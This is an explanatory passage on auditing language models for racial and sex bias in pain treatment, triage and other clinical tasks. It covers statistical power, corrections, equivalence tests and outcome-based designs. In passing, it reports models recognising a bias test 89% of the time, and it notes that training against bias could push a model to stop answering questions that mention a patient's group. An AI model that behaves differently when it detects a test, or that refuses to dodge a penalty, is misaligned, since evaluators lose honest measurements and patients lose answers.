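An evaluator who runs one case a hundred times learns a lot about that case and little about any other. The number of cases therefore limits what a test can show, however many answers it collects. Let $\tau$ be how much the true effect of identity varies between cases, $\sigma$ the run-to-run noise in a single pair and $r$ the number of pairs per case. The standard deviation of the cases' average differences is then

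$$s = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{r}}$$

With $\tau$ = 0.20, $\sigma$ = 0.39 and three pairs per case, $s$ is 0.30, or 30 percentage points. The smallest difference that a test with $k$ cases can reliably detect is

$$2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With 50 cases, the detectable difference is 2.80 × 0.30/√50 = 0.119, or about 12 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take (2.80 × 0.30/0.05)², or about 280, cases. Unlimited runs of the same 50 cases would reduce the detectable difference only to about 8 points, because they remove $\sigma$ but not $\tau$.

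Treating every answer as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Gemma 3 rated Hispanic women's pain 0.12 points higher than white men's when names were the only cue. The 95% confidence interval was 0.05 to 0.20 when Young and Matthews treated the 60 pairs as independent, but 0.00 to 0.28 when they grouped the pairs by the six cases they came from. Six cases can hardly produce a convincing result. If identity has no effect, each case's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. Even if all six differences have the same sign, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, which wouldn't survive a correction for testing several groups.

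### Correcting for many comparisons

Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the second part of their study. With a 5% threshold, these could produce up to 69 false findings on average even if identity never mattered, so they used two corrections. Within each model, they compared seven identities with white men and applied Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six and so on. In the first part of the study, this raised the p-value for Gemma's rating of Hispanic women from 0.015 to 0.10. Across all 1,386 comparisons, they controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results a study reports as real. If only one result had passed this correction, it would have needed a p-value below about 0.00004.

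The seven comparisons also all use the same white men as the reference group. If the model happens to rate those men low, the other seven groups will all look high, so seven differences in the same direction are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

How strict the correction should be depends on the question. A hospital that tests one model needs to correct only for its own comparisons, so a result that is not significant after correction for 1,386 comparisons might be significant in its smaller test. The hospital should list its comparisons in advance, or it will be tempted to leave out the ones that would weaken a finding.

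### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A test may find no significant difference because it had too few cases. To support the claim that there is no meaningful difference, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter to patients, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between groups. The groups are considered equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. An interval from −3 to +7 points would establish equivalence within 10 points, but not within 5.

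For pain ratings, Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point out of ten, half the change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain. For opioid decisions, they chose 10 percentage points. That is generous, because a model could pass with a disparity nearly as large as the 11-point gap between men and women in the emergency department study they cite.

Another check is to plant a known difference and see whether the analysis detects it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models on job applications, loan applications and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. They planted disparities in the triage rankings, in which the models ordered four patients by priority. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48. It estimated gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 at 0.03 and 0.08, but with confidence intervals that included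 zero. The method could therefore detect a large bias in triage but might miss a small one.

### Differences that the test itself creates

None of the 36 group differences that Vohra and Ravikiran had planned to test remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The order of the list mattered at least as much as any of them. The person listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest group difference in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The data are too imprecise to establish that list order matters more than race or sex, but an evaluator who always listed the white patient first could easily mistake an effect of order for an effect of race.

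A model with a low noise floor can still change its answers when the format of a question changes. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Repeating the test changed only 0.52% of the decisions, but swapping the order of the options changed between 38% and 73% of them in some models.

The cases can also differ between groups by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran tested reworded instructions on some of the job applications, but their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. These averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names. As a result, one rewording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01. Every group has to appear with every case, including in any subset analysed separately.

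Models may also detect that they are being tested. The models gave equal rankings to four applications that differed only in names suggesting different races, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They never offered that description for a single application. An evaluator should therefore show the model one patient at a time, as a hospital would.

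### Pain treatment in 17 models

The second part of the study by Young and Matthews follows most of this advice. It covers 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations and 58,080 answers.

Most of the evidence comes from the 50 main cases in *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021), which 17 of the configurations answered. A clinician wrote the cases, which cover cancer pain, other acute and chronic pain, and pain after surgery. In all 50, the patient should be offered an opioid, and the patient's race, sex and pronouns are left blank. Young and Matthews filled the blanks with four races and two sexes, or replaced the stated race and sex with a first name. They ran each version three times and asked the model to rate the pain, say whether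 it would offer the opioid and choose a low or high dose.

The study left out the patient's own pain score because two of the four models in a pilot copied it every time, which would hide any bias in how they judge pain.

No difference between patients survived the correction across the whole study. The equivalence tests on the Q-Pain cases, with 238 comparisons for each outcome, show how much that result can rule out:

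| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons shown to be equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 0.25 points out of 10 | 237 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 of 238 |
| High dose chosen | 10 percentage points | 222 of 238 |
| High dose chosen | 5 percentage points | 118 of 238 |

This is good evidence that race and sex made no meaningful difference to pain ratings. The evidence is much weaker for opioids, since half of the dose comparisons couldn't rule out a gap of 5 points. It is weaker still for the six cases from the first part of the study, which couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 points.

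Six differences remained significant after Holm's correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients over white men. In four, the pain rating was 0.15 to 0.17 points higher, which is too little to matter. The other two were larger. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. All six differences occurred when the case stated the patient's race, not when it gave only a name. This pattern fits the researchers' untested conjecture about stated race.

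The choice of model mattered far more. For the same white male patients, Gemma 3 12B chose the high dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. The clinician who wrote the cases recommended the low dose in all 50, although a high dose may be reasonable for some of them. Turning on reasoning made DeepSeek offer an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often. A full-precision copy of Gemma 3 12B, run through a commercial service, chose the high dose about 25 points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' computer, though the two also ran on different software. A hospital therefore can't rely on a test of the same model with other settings or from another supplier.

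### What the pain study leaves out

The models answered one short question at a time, in a fixed format, about a patient with no wider medical record. Young and Matthews didn't test dialect, insurance, housing or long hospital notes, and didn't analyse the models' written explanations. All prompts were in English. The proprietary models were small and inexpensive, so the results may not apply to the same companies' strongest models.

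The cases limit the result as well. Because an opioid is appropriate in all 50, the study can't show whether a model gives opioids too freely to one group. Logé and colleagues chose such cases to detect when patients are denied treatment they need. But many may be too clear-cut to expose a bias, since 9 of the 17 configurations offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time. Q-Pain has also been public since 2021, so some models may have learned the cases during training.

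The researchers did not preregister either part of the study, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results of the first part. This matters less for a null result than for a positive one, but it is a reason to repeat the study with new cases.

### Why earlier tests found more bias

The first test with Q-Pain did find bias. Logé and colleagues measured GPT-3's probability of refusing pain treatment and got 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for white men, a difference too consistent across cases to be chance. GPT-3 came out before developers routinely trained models with human feedback, so such training may have removed the gap in later models. But the gap was only 1.8 points, and Logé and colleagues could detect it because they read the probabilities directly. Detecting it from yes-or-no answers with a standard deviation of 0.30 would take about 2,200 cases, so the newer study can't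 show that a gap of this size has disappeared.

Other evidence on whether newer models are fairer is mixed. In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases, each presented with every combination of race and sex. The suggested opioid treatment didn't differ by race or sex, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. However, in *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5's decisions in 500 emergency cases varied with patients' social and demographic labels at least as much as GPT-4o's had, so progress between generations of models can't be the whole explanation.

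Differences in what the studies tested probably explain more. In the large Mount Sinai study of emergency patients, the most striking results concerned mental health assessments, often for homeless or LGBTQIA+ patients. The pain study included neither those assessments nor those patients. The preliminary version of the Mount Sinai study found an effect on urgency of under 2 points, which is also too small for the pain study to detect. Even on opioids, the findings don't clearly conflict. Leyfman's *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models* summarises a test of ten models on 1,000 pain cases, in which the models often recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. The few differences that Young and Matthews found within models for Black patients were in the same direction.

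In their own triage audit, Young and Matthews reported that swapping a patient's gender changed up to 43.8% of answers. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the audit gave no noise floor for comparison, so an unknown share of those changes would have happened without the swap. But noise can't explain why two of the five models clearly tended to give women the less urgent level, because random changes don't consistently favour one gender.

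An average difference of zero between groups can also hide a bias that appears only under certain conditions. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro rate pain and then judge false statements about racial biology. Overall, the ratings didn't differ by race, but Black patients were less likely to get a high rating where belief in the false statements was more common. The analysis combined the models' responses with those of 222 medical trainees, so it is weak evidence about the models. But it suggests checking whether a model's ratings change when the prompt or the patient's notes contain such a belief, which the pain study didn't do.

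## Checking suggestions against what happened to patients

A paired-case test can show that a patient's identity changes a model's answer, but not which answer was better. If a model rates a man with stomach pain as urgent and an otherwise identical woman as less urgent, either rating could be the mistake. The test also misses any error that the model makes in both versions of a case. An outcome-based test uses real patients whose outcomes are known. The evaluator gives the model only what the staff knew when they decided, then compares its suggestions with what happened to the patients.

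Many studies instead compare the model's answer with the nurse's or doctor's decision, because every record contains one. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews found that the best of their five models, Gemini-3-Flash, gave the same urgency level as the nurse in 44.3% of cases. It put 1.6% of patients at level 1, while the nurses put 16.8% there. A hospital can't tell from those figures alone how many of the disagreements were the model's mistakes, because nurses make mistakes too, and some groups suffer more from them. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* cites research on more than five million emergency visits in which about a third of the most urgent patients got the wrong level. It also reports that Black men were 41% more likely than white women to get a level that was not urgent enough.

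Few studies examine how AI triage affects different groups of real patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. The findings on equity were projections that depended on assumptions, not observed results.

### Error rates by group

The simplest design is to run the model on past records and calculate its error rates and calibration for each group. The evaluator has to remove anything written after the decision, because it can give away the answer. Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2025), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, deleted the discharge instructions from hospital notes before using models to predict which patients would die within a year. A mention of hospice care in those instructions would have revealed that the patient was dying.

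They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and a small Llama 3 model on six tasks. Two were predicting death within a year and readmission within 90 days from hospital notes. Two others were judging from an interview whether the person had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or neither. The last two were predicting whether people in a coaching programme would meet their next exercise goal, and answering examination questions about patients of particular ethnic groups.

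The models did poorly on several tasks. GPT-4 was right about 77% of patients when predicting death but only 55% when predicting readmission, where guessing would get 50%. Llama 3 classified everyone in the interviews as having schizophrenia, so the gaps between its results for different groups were exactly zero, but equal results are no reason to trust a model that can't do the task.

In the prediction of death, GPT-4 predicted survival 8.2 percentage points less often for Black patients than for white patients. Among patients who did survive, it was right 3.5 points less often if they were Black. Zhou and colleagues count survival as the favourable prediction, so both gaps look like a disadvantage for Black patients. But they had chosen the sample so that each group contained roughly equal numbers of survivors and deaths. If the numbers were exactly equal, the overall gap is the average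 of the gap among survivors and the gap $x$ among patients who died:

$$\frac{-3.5 + x}{2} = -8.2 \quad \text{so} \quad x = -12.9$$

GPT-4 therefore wrongly predicted survival about 13 points less often for Black patients who died than for white patients who died. If a hospital used the prediction to offer extra care, the model would miss a larger share of the white patients who needed it. If the hospital used it to rule out patients for a major operation, the model would wrongly rule out a larger share of the Black patients who would survive. An evaluator can't call a gap a disadvantage without knowing how the hospital will use the prediction.

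Telling the models the patient's demographic details had mixed effects. Without them, Llama 3 predicted no readmission 9.3 percentage points less often for Black patients than for white patients. The gap was 26.7 points when the details were included. Adding them also lowered Claude 3's accuracy in predicting death from 72.6% to 50.8%, but most of GPT-4's gaps in favourable predictions shrank. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but a hospital should still test a model with the same patient details it will receive in use.

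On the examination questions, GPT-4 got 84% right when the question concerned white patients and 62% when it concerned Black patients. The two groups of questions differed, so those about Black patients may have been harder. When GPT-4 could search the web for guidelines, the scores rose to 88% and 86%. Missing knowledge may therefore explain much of the gap, although the search could also have found the answers to some of the questions.

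### When the gap comes from the patients

Hedden's coin example showed that even a perfect predictor can make more mistakes about one group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues worked out when to expect this in real data and how an evaluator can check for it.

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients with clear symptoms and 30% of patients with vague ones, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 80% of patients have clear symptoms, but in group B only 40% do. The error rates are then

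$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 14\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 22\%$$

Group B's error rate is eight points higher, even though the model is equally accurate for patients with the same kind of symptoms. To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues give each patient a weight so that the whole population has the same mix of symptoms as group B. They then calculate

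$$T_B = \text{error rate in group B} - \text{error rate in the reweighted population}$$

Here the reweighted population also has an error rate of 22%, so $T_B$ is zero and the mix of symptoms explains the whole gap. If the model were instead wrong about 40% of group B's vague cases but still only 30% of group A's, group B's error rate would rise to 28%. With groups of equal size, the reweighted population's rate would be 26.5%, leaving 1.5 points that the mix of symptoms doesn't explain. This gap is small because the reweighted population includes group B. Reweighting only group A to match group B would give a rate of 22% and an unexplained gap of six points.

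Symptoms aren't always the right thing to hold constant. The choice depends on how the groups differ:

| How the groups differ | What to hold constant |
|---|---|
| The mix of symptoms differs, but the same symptoms mean the same risk | Symptoms |
| The disease rate differs, but sick patients look alike in both groups, and so do healthy ones | Whether the patient has the disease |
| The same symptoms mean different risks | The predicted risk |

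The second option works only if the model ignores the patient's group, which is hard to guarantee when it reads notes that state the patient's sex. The third amounts to checking calibration in each group, and it explains a gap only if the model already predicts as well as possible for both groups. Heart attacks are an example of the third case, because a lack of chest pressure is less reassuring in a woman than in a man.

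A model with a $T_B$ of zero can still make avoidable errors. In the first example, the 30% error rate for vague symptoms might be unavoidable, or the developer might have trained the model on too few such cases. If a better model could halve that rate, group B's error rate would fall from 22% to 13% and group A's from 14% to 11%. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate poor training from unavoidable error. A hospital can look for avoidable error by giving the same records to another model or to clinicians. Pfohl and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and American census records, so it has had little testing in medicine.

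### How often recommended tests prove positive

An evaluator who compares only how often each group gets a test can't tell too little testing from too much. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) examined 3.7 million emergency visits by patients who went home with a diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients had lower odds of being tested than white patients. The researchers suggest that white patients may have had more unnecessary tests, though the difference could also mean that doctors neglected Black patients.

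Test results provide some of the missing information. The economist Gary Becker proposed a similar check for bank loans. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants.

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients in each of two groups. It recommends scans for 300 patients in group A and 200 in group B, and 30 of group A's scans and 40 of group B's are positive. Group B gets fewer scans, but each is twice as likely to be positive (20% versus 10%). The natural explanation is that the model applies a higher risk threshold to group B before recommending a scan. A language model may never calculate a risk, but if it understates group B's symptoms, the effect is the same.

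The same figures can also arise without a stricter threshold. This table gives the number of patients at each level of risk in group A and in two possible versions of group B:

| | Group A | Group B, stricter threshold | Group B, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at 1% risk | 700 | 500 | 800 |
| Patients at 5% risk | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Patients at 20% risk | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Model recommends a scan at | 5% or more | 20% or more | 5% or more |
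| Scans | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Positive scans | 30 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Sick patients without a scan | 7 | 20 | 8 |

In the first version of group B, the model does not suggest a scan for 300 patients whose risk is as high as that of 200 patients in group A who get one. In the second version, the model applies the same rule to everyone, and group B's scans are more often positive only because its patients are either clearly at risk or clearly not, while many of group A's are in between. The two versions differ only in the patients who had no scan, so the scan results can't show which version is true.

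Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. The share of positive scans is an average over everyone scanned, including patients far above the threshold, but only patients close to the threshold show how strict it is. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which the figures don't even show which group is treated unfairly. Police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find something in 39% and 44% of those searches. This could happen if police search red drivers when the chance of finding something seems to be at least 30% and blue drivers when it seems to be at least 35%, which is unfair to red drivers. It could also happen with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which is unfair to blue drivers.

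Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that such reversals can't happen if the ratio between the two groups' numbers moves in only one direction as risk rises. Under that condition, a group with both fewer scans and a higher share of positive results must face a stricter threshold. The first version of group B in the table meets the condition, because the number of group B patients per group A patient rises from 0.7 at 1% risk to 1.5 at 5% and 2 at 20%. In the second version the ratio falls from 1.1 to 0 and then rises to 2, so the proof doesn't apply.

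Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches. They expect it to hold where accurate decisions are about equally difficult for both groups. This assumption is risky in medicine because a disease may cause typical symptoms in one group and vague ones in another. A hospital that finds this pattern has good reason to suspect a stricter threshold, but should look at the patients' risks before concluding that it exists.

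A higher share of positive results in one group is weaker evidence that doctors hold that group to a stricter standard for testing if they don't also test it less often. *Beyond the clot*, a study of 659 emergency patients scanned for a blood clot in the lung, found clots in 12.3% of those under 50 and 25.2% of those over 70. Clots become more common with age, so older patients' scans would be positive more often even if doctors used the same threshold for everyone.

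Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test that estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. It relies on data from many police departments and assumes that differences between departments affect the spread of risk in the same way for every race. Emma Pierson later applied this kind of test to medicine in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020).

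An evaluator can also find borderline patients directly by running a language model several times on each case. If the model recommends a scan in about half of the runs, the patient is close to the model's threshold. Among such patients whose doctors ordered a scan, a higher rate of positive results in group B would be better evidence of a stricter threshold for that group than a higher rate among all scans.

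### Pairs of patients with known outcomes

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas combined real outcomes with a controlled change to the record. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the study. The researchers took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, although only one of each pair later got worse. They then asked three open models to choose which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. With only neutral clinical information, all three chose the right patient at rates well above chance.

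The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who later deteriorated and asked the model again. If the model switched to the other patient, it made a mistake that could delay care for the sicker person. An ordinary paired-case test can't show that a changed answer is a mistake, because it doesn't include the correct answer. The design also avoids infra-marginality, because the model ranks two patients rather than applying a threshold.

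Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. The effects varied a lot between models, and each percentage is the highest for any model.

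The researchers tested the effect of wording by describing substance use, one of the other details, in different ways. One version of a record contained "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and another "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". For frequent visitors, they compared "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". According to Alexander, the stigmatising version caused more harmful changes in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

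These phrases differ in medical content as well as tone. A patient who injected heroin today has different medical risks from one who is stable on treatment, and the neutral phrase leaves out the number of visits. The result is good evidence that such descriptions affect the models, but it can't show how much of the effect comes from stigma.

The main result has a similar problem. The added detail didn't come from that patient's record, so the patient's outcome can't show whether the detail is a useful warning sign in general. Suppose frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill. A model that gave them slightly lower priority would then be right more often than wrong across all patients, even though it would be wrong whenever the frequent visitor was the one who deteriorated. To settle this, an evaluator would have to pair real frequent visitors with similar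 patients and check whether the model lowers the frequent visitors' priority by more than their outcomes justify. The evaluator should also measure the noise floor for these pairs.

The result for race fits the small or absent effects of stated race in most of the triage and pain studies. The models could still serve some racial groups worse than others, because the details that did matter may be more common in those groups' records. Suppose 20% of group B's records and 10% of group A's describe the patient as a frequent visitor, and this description causes the model to wrongly lower the priority of 9% of those patients. The model would then make this mistake for 1.8% of group B and 0.9% of group A.

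The study also had models compare two patients at a time, while a triage nurse has to compare everyone in the waiting room. Both hospitals are academic centres in the United States. Jarrett advises testing each AI tool against real patients' outcomes before using it, because bias varies so much between models.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Hospitals often know what happened to only some of their patients. For example, a scan result exists only if someone ordered the scan. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the problem of selective labels, where past human decisions leave the true outcome unknown for some cases. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias.

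Missing outcomes can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose 100 patients in each group have a disease, and a model detects 95% of the cases with clear symptoms and 30% of those with vague ones. Doctors test everyone with clear symptoms. Among patients with vague symptoms, they test everyone in group A but only a quarter of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with clear symptoms | 80 | 60 |
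| Sick patients with vague symptoms | 20 | 40 |
| – of whom doctors test | 20 | 10 |
| Model's true positive rate among tested patients | 82% | 86% |
| Model's true positive rate among all sick patients | 82% | 69% |

The model misses 31% of group B's cases and 18% of group A's, but an evaluator who had only the test results would conclude that it works slightly better for group B. Most of the cases it misses in group B are patients whom the doctors missed too.

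Doctors also use information that the model may not have when they choose whom to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examines this for programs that predict heart attacks from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. If a patient has a normal ECG but describes worrying symptoms, a doctor may order further tests. Tested patients with normal ECGs are then sicker than untested patients with normal ECGs. A program that learns only from tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of higher risk, and it will look accurate if evaluators check it only on tested patients.

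Evaluators can try to correct for this by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. That fails if doctors never test a certain kind of patient, because there is nobody to give more weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using decisions on which experts consistently agree. This is sensible when the experts are right, but if they all dismiss the same symptom in women, the evaluator will record those women as healthy. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) instead uses outside medical knowledge to limit the plausible range of risk among untested patients.

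Treatment can also hide an outcome. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) splits patients into two groups to evaluate predictions of neurological recovery. When a patient's outcome is certain, the researchers score the model against it. Otherwise, they compare the model's prediction with experts' judgements of what would have happened. Evaluators who use this method should report the two results separately, because the experts may share the treating doctors' biases.

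Good treatment can also make a patient look as if they never needed it. Suppose two patients arrive with the same infection. The patient from group A gets antibiotics an hour sooner and recovers, while the patient from group B deteriorates. A model that gave both high priority would appear to have been wrong about the patient from group A. If group A regularly gets faster care, its patients will seem to need less care, and the model will seem to raise more false alarms about them. This could also affect pairs like Jarrett's, in which the patient who stayed well may have had better care.

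When doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the records list those patients as healthy, which hides the model's failure to detect the disease. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing outcomes that depend less on a clinician's judgement, such as deaths and cancer registry entries, over diagnoses from the same visit. A serious diagnosis within the next 30 days can also reveal an illness that doctors first overlooked, though such follow-up still misses patients who go to a different hospital or can't afford to come back. Hospital admission is a weaker outcome because doctors decide whom to admit. DeepSeek-V3.1's predictions matched admissions about equally well for both sexes, but if doctors admit women too rarely, the model could still underestimate women's needs.

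### Small groups

A hospital may have thousands of records and still know very little about how a model performs for a particular group. The coaching task in the study by Zhou and colleagues had only 60 test cases. Among participants who met their goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted that they would 15 percentage points more often for Black participants than for Hispanic ones, and 16 points less often for women than for men. If half of the participants met their goal and the groups were equal in size, each rate is based on about 15 people, so one person changes it by 6.7 points. With a true positive rate of about 80%, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 29 points either side of each gap, so gaps of this size are weak evidence of unfairness.

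The number of sick patients limits the comparison more than the number of records does, because only sick patients count towards the true positive rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 70%, an evaluator needs

$$\frac{2.80^2 \times (0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{0.1^2} \approx 290$$

sick patients in each group. If 5% of patients have the condition, that means 5,800 records per group. For a group that makes up 2% of visits, the hospital would need records of 290,000 visits, and more if many outcomes are missing.

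Hospitals can get closer to the number of patients they need by pooling their results. Merging several small groups into one "other" category also raises the number, but errors in opposite directions can then cancel out, and the average may not describe any of the groups. If even the pooled records contain too few patients, hospitals can still use a paired-case test, because clinicians can write as many cases as they need about a group the hospital rarely sees.

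## Reducing unjustified differences and reporting what remains

When a test finds an unjustified difference, developers and hospitals can try to remove it by changing the data, the labels, the patient information given to the model or the prompt, or by training the model further. A hospital that buys a finished model usually controls only the prompt and the patient information. The evaluator should compare the model's accuracy for each group before and after any change, because a gap can also close when the better-served group starts getting worse answers.

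### Changing the data

Collecting more records from an underrepresented group helps only if the records are correct. Even then, halving the sampling error takes four times as many patients.

Reweighting is cheaper, because it only makes existing records count for more. Suppose a developer has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B and wants both groups to count equally. Each record from group A gets a weight of 500/900, or 0.56, and each record from group B a weight of 5. Statisticians measure the cost in precision with the effective sample size:

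$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

An estimate that covers both groups is about as precise with the thousand weighted records as it would be with 360 unweighted ones. A mistake in one of group B's records also counts nine times as much as a mistake in one of group A's. If a single rule has to serve both groups, as in the earlier drug-dose example, balancing mostly moves error from one group to the other.

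### Correcting the labels

When the records misstate what a group of patients needs, the developer has to find a better label. Changing the label removed most of the disparity in the American care-management program, whose developer could use measures of health already in the records.

Missed diagnoses are harder to correct because the missing information isn't in the records. A hospital could test a random sample of patients to estimate what share of cases its doctors detect. In the earlier example, the records showed the disease in 6% of group B, but the true rate was 10%. A small sample might show only that doctors detect between 50% and 70% of cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 8.6% to 12%.

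This corrects the group's rate but doesn't identify the patients whom doctors missed, and a model that learns from individual records needs a correct label for each one. Clinicians can relabel old cases without seeing who the patient was, but their time is expensive. Relabelling also can't restore details that nobody recorded. If nurses recorded fewer details of women's chest pain, a fair-minded expert who reads the notes will still underrate that pain.

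### Hiding the patient's identity

A hospital can delete names, race, sex and similar details before the model reads a record. The model then can't respond to those details, so a paired-case test that changes only them will find only noise. That result would be misleading, because other parts of the record can still reveal the patient's group, as the discharge summaries did to Google's Gemma model.

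Hiding identity also removes justified differences. In the earlier example of a man and a woman without chest pressure, each starting at a 10% risk of heart attack, the missing symptom lowered his risk to 3% and hers to 6%. A model that isn't given the patient's sex has to use an average. With equal numbers of men and women, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and both patients' estimated risk is 4.5%. If the hospital orders further tests above 5%, the woman misses tests she should have.

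It is better to decide for each task which details to remove. A triage model has little need for a patient's name or insurer, but it needs age and sex. Housing shouldn't affect how soon a patient is seen, but a model that helps plan the patient's discharge should take into account that they have nowhere to go. The hospital also has to keep a record of the details it removes, or it can't compare outcomes between groups.

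### Further training

A developer can fine-tune a model on cases that differ only in the patient's identity and share the same right answer, in the hope that it learns to disregard identity. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, tried this with difficult cases published by the medical journal *JAMA*. They wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions and added different ethnic backgrounds. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 multiple-choice examples, balanced by gender and ethnicity. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with versions that left out gender or ethnicity:

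| Patient described as | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

The gap between women and men shrank from 1.6 points to 1.0. The gap between the ethnic groups with the best and worst results grew from 6.0 points to 7.9, and Black patients went from the best results to the worst. In a test of 200 cases, 2.5 points is five answers, so chance may explain some of these changes. Still, balanced training examples didn't guarantee balanced results. The researchers also excluded pregnancy and women's health, so the test can't show whether the fine-tuned model still treats women differently when it should.

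They fine-tuned a second version to write explanations and scored how strongly its wording was associated with women or men. For female patients, the score fell from 3.02 to 0.13, where zero is neutral. But explanations for every ethnic group shifted towards language associated with men. No clinicians took part in the study, so it is hard to say whether either change would matter to a patient.

Developers can also use preference training, in which reviewers mark the answer that treats the patient properly. The result depends on the reviewers' judgement, and the training limits how much the model can change by penalising it for moving away from the original. Such training did not bring Llama 2's rankings of how common each disease is among racial groups any closer to the real rates.

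Zahraei and Shakeri (2024), in *Detecting Bias and Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, write the goal of training against bias as making this total as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{bias}}$$

The first term measures how badly the model answers, the second measures how biased its answers are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. If $\lambda$ is too large, the easiest way for the model to reduce the total may be to stop answering questions that mention a patient's group.

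### A near-perfect score on BiasMD

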